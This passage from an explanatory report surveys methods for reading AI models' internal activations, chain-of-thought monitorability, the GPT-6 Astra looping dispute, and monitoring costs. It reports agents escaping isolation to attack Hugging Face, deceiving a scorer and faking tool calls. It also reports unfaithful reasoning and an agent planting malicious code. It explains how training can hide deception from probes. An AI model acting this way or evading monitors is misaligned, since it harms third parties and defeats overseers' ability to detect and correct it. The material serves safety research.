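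On school maths problems, by contrast, all the models needed at least some of their vectors. The CODI experiment on Llama found the same. One model trained to answer in all three ways scored 36.7% on a standard set of school problems when answering directly, 41.6% with vectors and 42.1% with written reasoning.

### Recovering a whole solution

For the maths problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked as most likely at each vector and searched them for a complete correct solution. Every intermediate result had to appear, at a later position than the numbers used to calculate it. When a model's answer was right, they found a correct solution in 65–93% of cases, depending on the model. They found solutions to unrelated problems in only 2–8% of cases, even when they counted the best of five, so chance matches can't explain most of the correct solutions they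 found.

The range also counts numbers in the question as found. Without this allowance, the rate for Coconut on GPT-2 Small fell from 93% to 65%, and the rates for the other three models fell to 8–17%. Those models usually stored the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. For instance, the vectors might contain 30 and 40, and the reader has to work out from the question that these are 10 × 3 and 5 × 8.

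When a model's answer was wrong, its vectors still encoded a correct solution 24–36% of the time, but they encoded an incorrect one more strongly. Finding a sensible solution in the vectors therefore doesn't show that the model followed it. For the remaining wrong answers, the vectors contained no correct solution, and knowing the right steps doesn't help a developer discover which wrong steps the model took.

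Dilgren and Wiegreffe addressed this with a second method that doesn't need a known solution. It takes the top number at each vector, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. If a vector shows 30 and the candidate step is 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should change the 30 to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the method recovered a solution for 93% of correct answers when every step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% when every step had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower.

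If the method can't recover the steps, that could therefore warn a developer that an answer is unreliable, but the developer would also have no explanation in the cases that most need one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the models skip steps when they answer incorrectly, though the method could also be missing steps that took an unexpected form. The method worked only on problems in which every number was different and fitted into a single token.

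### Silent failures

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, looked for wrong answers that show no sign of trouble inside the model. They ran each problem twice and compared the activations at every layer. If $\mu$ is the average similarity between the two runs and $\sigma^2$ is its variance across layers, the stability score is

$$S = \mu\,(1 - \min(\sigma^2, 1))$$

They called a wrong answer a silent failure if $S$ was at least 0.65. Silent failures occurred on 44 of 500 school maths problems (8.8%).

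The result is weak evidence about latent reasoning models, because the study tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an ordinary transformer. The measurements also conflict. Sahoo and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.96 between runs, which by their formula should give a score of at least 0.88, but the average score was 0.60. They also report that their overall measure of faithful reasoning was higher for correct answers (0.79 against 0.56) but negatively correlated with correctness. They attribute the conflict to the threshold they used. A model can reach a wrong answer by a stable process, as they warn, but the 8.8% figure is not a usable estimate of how often this happens.

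### Less evidence on recurrent depth

Interpretability researchers have studied looped models less than Coconut and CODI. Lu, Yang and colleagues searched one looped model for intermediate results but not for whole solutions, and looked only at problems it had solved. Researchers can in principle apply a lens or probe to the activation after every loop. But the same layers are used in early and late loops, so researchers have to determine both what an activation contains and which stage of the computation it belongs to.

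The *Full-bandwidth transformer*, published in August 2026, still writes tokens, but combines each new token's input vector with the final activation from the previous position. In a model of about a billion parameters, this shortened written solutions to maths problems without reducing accuracy, but the solutions were no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow instructions. A model like this could write a chain of thought that looks complete while also carrying information in activations, which a text monitor can't detect.

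### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought recurrent depth to wide attention on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra. It reported that the technique improved Astra's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible.

OpenAI did not publish Astra's architecture with the release. Kahn reports that several OpenAI researchers criticised the coverage and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that the depth of Astra's "computation graph" was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Both a model that runs its layers twice and an ordinary model with more layers could meet that description. Pachocki did not say whether the figure was for one token or a whole response, which would matter if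 Astra's loops shared storage.

An independent benchmark raised doubts about how much the depth figure reveals. Models had to follow long lists of simple calculations and give only the final value. Astra could handle lists roughly four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4. Some of this advantage came from statistical shortcuts, but Astra still led by a factor of about three on versions designed to prevent them. The results show that a limit on depth is a poor guide to how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. They don't prove that Astra has a hidden channel between tokens, because better training could also teach a model to do more with the same depth. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-4 suggests that training matters.

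In the system card for Astra, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability. In its tests, a second model used Astra's chain of thought, its actions or both to determine what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. With the chain of thought alone, this second model did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty. Much of the gap closed when the chains were long.

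The gap remained even then on two tests. One involved destructive actions. In the other, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought gave a reason that appeared independent of the opinion. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, though partly because Astra was worse at hiding a leak of confidential figures when told to leak them.

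### Did the architecture cause the decline?

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. When told to follow a rule such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that can control its written reasoning may still need it, and shorter chains were the main cause of the lower monitorability. OpenAI did find that the increase in control correlated with the increase in what its models can do without written reasoning.

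Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three other reasons why OpenAI can rely less on monitoring chains of thought. Models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without any written reasoning. Improved pretraining would shorten chains of thought in an ordinary transformer too. OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a similar model trained without loops to separate this effect from that of looping, and it has published no such comparison.

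### The dispute over looped designs

The strongest reactions came before OpenAI clarified how limited the looping was. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". After Pachocki's statement, some critics softened their view of Astra itself but still worried about the precedent. If looping improves performance, developers will be tempted to add more, and each increase may look small compared with the last.

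Critics also pointed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. If the models had planned in vectors, investigators would have had to rely on the models' actions and whatever reasoning interpretability could recover.

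Defenders of limited looping reply that it resembles adding layers, which developers have always done. More capable models also tend to write less for the same task, whether or not they have loops. Looping also has benefits, although their size is disputed. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that matched looped and ordinary models for computation per token, total size and memory, estimated a saving of only 6.8–18% in training. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from how the models were compared, because looping saves the memory needed for extra weights but each loop still has to be computed.

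Both positions can be right, depending on the model's depth. Doubling the layers per token adds little compared with a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, so a model limited to that would still have to reason in text on long tasks. A model with a hundred loops, or with storage shared between tokens, might not need to. In practice, outsiders can't tell which kind of model they are dealing with.

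Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks developers to report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and to have a third party verify the figures. Interviews with staff and a way for them to report violations could be enough for this, so the verifier would not need to see the architecture. Redwood also wants developers to measure whether a new design improves unwritten reasoning more than it improves overall ability. This second measure is useful because it would register a jump like Astra's even if the reported depth barely changed. OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to test alignment, but it doesn't specify the limit.

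### Would the readings work on larger models?

The vectors in Coconut and CODI are readable partly because of their training. Coconut's vectors replace written steps one by one, and CODI's have to lead to the same final state as a written solution. The tasks were mostly short sums whose intermediate values are single tokens, so the logit lens could show each value directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be a product of this training, and that the same methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

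A separate Redwood Research post on opaque serial depth gives a more general reason for caution. Chains of thought are readable because models first learn to predict human text, which gives the words they write roughly their usual meanings. If a model learned to reason in vectors through reinforcement learning alone, it would be rewarded only for its answer, and the vectors could take any form that later forward passes could use.

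Model size may affect how readable the reasoning is, even when the training stays the same. With Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, the share of recovered solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower in Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 Small for Coconut, but differed by no more than 8 points for CODI. Two models per design are too few to establish a trend, and the larger one is very small by current standards, but the Coconut result is a reason not to assume that the reasoning stays readable in larger models.

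The small-model results show that reasoning in vectors isn't inherently unreadable, but they are weak evidence that the logit lens would work on a large model that never learned from written steps. Patching is more likely to work because it tests what a vector does, whether or not the vector resembles a word. But in the CODI experiment, the researchers could choose which vectors to swap only because they already knew the intermediate values, which nobody would know for an open-ended task. Probes and trained describers have a related problem, since both need examples or starting descriptions of what the vectors contain, and a model that writes no steps provides neither.

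If OpenAI's account is accurate, Astra learned from human text, still writes a chain of thought and uses only limited looping. Results from large ordinary transformers are therefore probably a better guide to it than results from CODI. Interpretability methods that work on those transformers would still need testing on activations from inside Astra's loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's results underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

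## What the methods cost and how developers use them

Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights or help from someone who has that access. Developers have it for their own models, but outsiders have it only for open-weight models such as Gemma and Qwen. For closed models, *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations instead. This shows how the smaller model represents the text, but not what the closed model computed.

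### What each method needs

Given access, the methods still differ greatly in how much data and computing power they take.

| Method | Labelled examples | Preparation | Work per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | One matrix multiplication |
| J-lens | None | Average derivatives over about 1,000 short prompts | Two matrix multiplications |
| Linear probe | Hundreds to over 100,000 | Fit one vector | One weighted sum |
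| SAE | None, but the features need labels | Train a network on many activations | One matrix multiplication |
| Attribution graph | None, but the features need labels | Train transcoders for all layers | One graph per output token, and often an hour or two of an expert's time |
| Activation oracle | About 400,000, plus 600,000 made from plain text | Train one language model | A short written answer |
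| NLA | None, but another model writes the starting summaries | Train two language models together | About 500 tokens of text |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that training an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. This figure covers only the reinforcement learning, which raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. They warn that the full process may be too expensive for the largest models, although Anthropic has trained an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6.

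Running an NLA is also expensive. If it writes 500 tokens about each activation, then describing one layer of a 10,000-token transcript produces

$$10{,}000 \times 500 = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of anything much longer than this, so Anthropic's audits sample tokens. Describing a sample of 50 takes about 25,000 tokens, and another language model can grade the descriptions.

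A linear probe tests for only one property, but it takes almost no extra compute to run because the monitored model has already computed the activations. A model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per activation needs very roughly one multiplication per parameter, or 8 billion, to process a token, and the probe adds 4,096. An NLA based on the same model needs about 4 trillion multiplications to write its 500 tokens, nearly a billion times as many as the probe.

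### Probes in a live product

Google DeepMind uses probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. The probes in the experiments read activations from the user's prompt, so they detect something already in the text. Google DeepMind uses activations here because of cost, and the deployment is not evidence that probes can catch unverbalised reasoning in practice.

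The best Gemini probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes use about a million times less computation. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found that linear probes were only as accurate as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The best Gemini probes weren't linear, which may explain some of the difference between these results.

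Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short harmful passage can disappear in a long document. Suppose 10 tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score −1:

$$\text{average} = \frac{10 \times 5 - 9{,}990 \times 1}{10{,}000} = -0.994, \qquad \text{maximum} = 5$$

Averaging a prompt's token scores can make it look harmless even when the highest score does not. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a probe that looks for several patterns and takes the highest-scoring token for each. Another design takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which should make it less sensitive to a single odd token. Training directly on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

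They also combined a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, and Flash decides the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. None of this significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to get past the monitor.

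### Audits before release

Anthropic uses internal readings to look for things a model hasn't written. Its findings on awareness of tests and graders in Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came partly from pre-release audits. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditors usually begin with only a vague idea of why a model behaved oddly. They read NLA descriptions to form a more specific hypothesis, then test it with a method such as an attribution graph.

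Anthropic's researchers used the NLA in this way to investigate a fault they call "answer thrashing". Opus 4.6 would repeatedly give a wrong answer, such as 48, while its written calculations kept arriving at the correct one, 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers in the training data. The fault was obvious from the chain of thought but its cause was not, so they looked for the cause in the activations.

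OpenAI relies mainly on chains of thought. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They found that developers were starting to deploy simple methods such as linear probes for some purposes, but were using more advanced methods only experimentally in audits. *Loss of Oversight* calls methods that read a model's internals a "promising backstop", but says they are not mature enough to make up for the loss of readable chains of thought.

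### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research.

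METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long and the researchers had six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit. These agents made mistakes, including inventing differences between two datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. A few of the attackers had also been running Sol, and METR could not rule out that its own agents had been deceptive.

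METR does not describe examining any activations. The researchers could not have examined those of the model behind most of the attack because they could not run the model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. A developer can recreate activations by running the same model over a saved transcript, but only if the model is still available. Saving activations in advance takes a lot of space. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, stored at two bytes per number, 10,000 tokens need about 2.6 gigabytes and a million tokens need about 260 gigabytes.

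OpenAI's technical report describes reviews of chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of training and test runs. Henry searched both reports for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither. The published investigations therefore relied on text, though OpenAI may have done other, unpublished work.

Reading the agents' activations may not have changed the main findings. According to OpenAI, the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the automated scorer. The investigators' biggest problem was the amount of text, and an NLA would have made it worse by producing about a billion tokens for a two-million-token transcript. A probe could have searched everything with little compute, but someone would first have had to decide what to look for and find examples of it.

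Activations might have helped more with records that the agents had altered. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two examined different records. A probe for deception might have flagged suspicious passages, but the researchers would still have needed other evidence of what the agent had done.

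OpenAI's main change to its monitoring has been to extend chain-of-thought monitoring, which also relies on text, to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For future incidents, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run all the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could reproduce a model's behaviour through an ordinary interface, but they would need deeper access to read its activations.

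### Why developers should not train against a reading

If a probe detects deception, a developer might be tempted to train the model until the probe stops detecting it. Training would then minimise something like

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\sigma(w \cdot h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model does its task, $\sigma(w \cdot h)$ is the probe's score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The model can lower the penalty by becoming honest, but it can also lower it by representing deception differently.

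Suppose the activation $h$ is (3, 0) when the model deceives, and the probe's direction $w$ is (1, 0), so $w \cdot h$ is 3. Training could change the activation to (0, 3) and adjust the later layers to use the second number instead of the first. Then $w \cdot h$ falls to 0, but the model behaves exactly as before. The developer has lost the warning and may believe the model no longer deceives.

This can happen in practice. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a similar risk for written reasoning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), since training on a chain of thought may make it less useful to monitors. The Forum accepts that future research could still show such training to be worthwhile. Training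 on activations might also prove worthwhile, but a developer would then need another way to check for deception.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running an NLA on every token of a large reinforcement learning run is infeasible, whereas SAEs and linear probes might scale that far. The methods that take the least compute to monitor with are therefore also the easiest to train against. As a precaution, developers can keep some methods out of training and use them only in audits.

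### When a reader needs refitting

Even without such pressure, a reader can become inaccurate because it is fitted to one version of a model. Further training may move a concept to a different direction, so the old probe measures something else. A model of a different size may have activations of a different length, so the old probe can't be used on it.

Developers may not need to train a new NLA from scratch after a small change to a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transferred well between versions of a model with different later training, though they did not study this carefully. Anthropic typically trains its NLAs from early versions of a Claude model. When an NLA no longer fits a new version, its reconstructions get worse, which gives developers some evidence of the problem without needing labels. To check a probe, they have to test it again on labelled examples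 from the new version.

Probes can fail even when the model hasn't changed, as the Gemini probes did on long prompts. *Loss of Oversight* warns that future systems may keep updating their weights between sessions, in which case developers might have to refit probes constantly. These systems may also store memories as vectors instead of text, which would give developers another kind of internal state to interpret.

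### Disagreement about long agentic tasks

Most of the successful readings come from short prompts, but developers worry most about agents that work for hours with many tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought" (quoted by Henry). The Hugging Face incident involved all four.

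The interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. Its essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Henry also discusses, claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, contrary to the usual view that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. But the figures come from preliminary audits, and the one graph from a trillion-parameter model shows a hand-picked part. Understanding individual neurons would also not be enough to follow an agent through a million tokens.

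Others argue that internal readings can be useful even if they aren't reliable on their own. Neel Nanda, a member of the Google DeepMind team, regards interpretability as one of several layers of defence, useful if its errors differ from those of the other layers. Suppose a text monitor and a probe each miss 30% of bad actions. Together they miss only 9% if their errors are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same actions.

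Henry thinks probes will probably make different mistakes from text monitors because they don't depend on what an agent chooses to write, but acknowledges not having tested them on agents that know about the probe. *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, also argues that internal signals could add to text monitoring. Its main example is an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to influence the project's maintainer. Standard security monitoring caught that agent, so the example is stronger evidence of the danger than of the need for internal readings.

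The SHADE-Arena results of Hollinsworth and colleagues are newer evidence for probes. But the monitors their probes outperformed were not given the agents' reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much a probe would add to the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI now uses.
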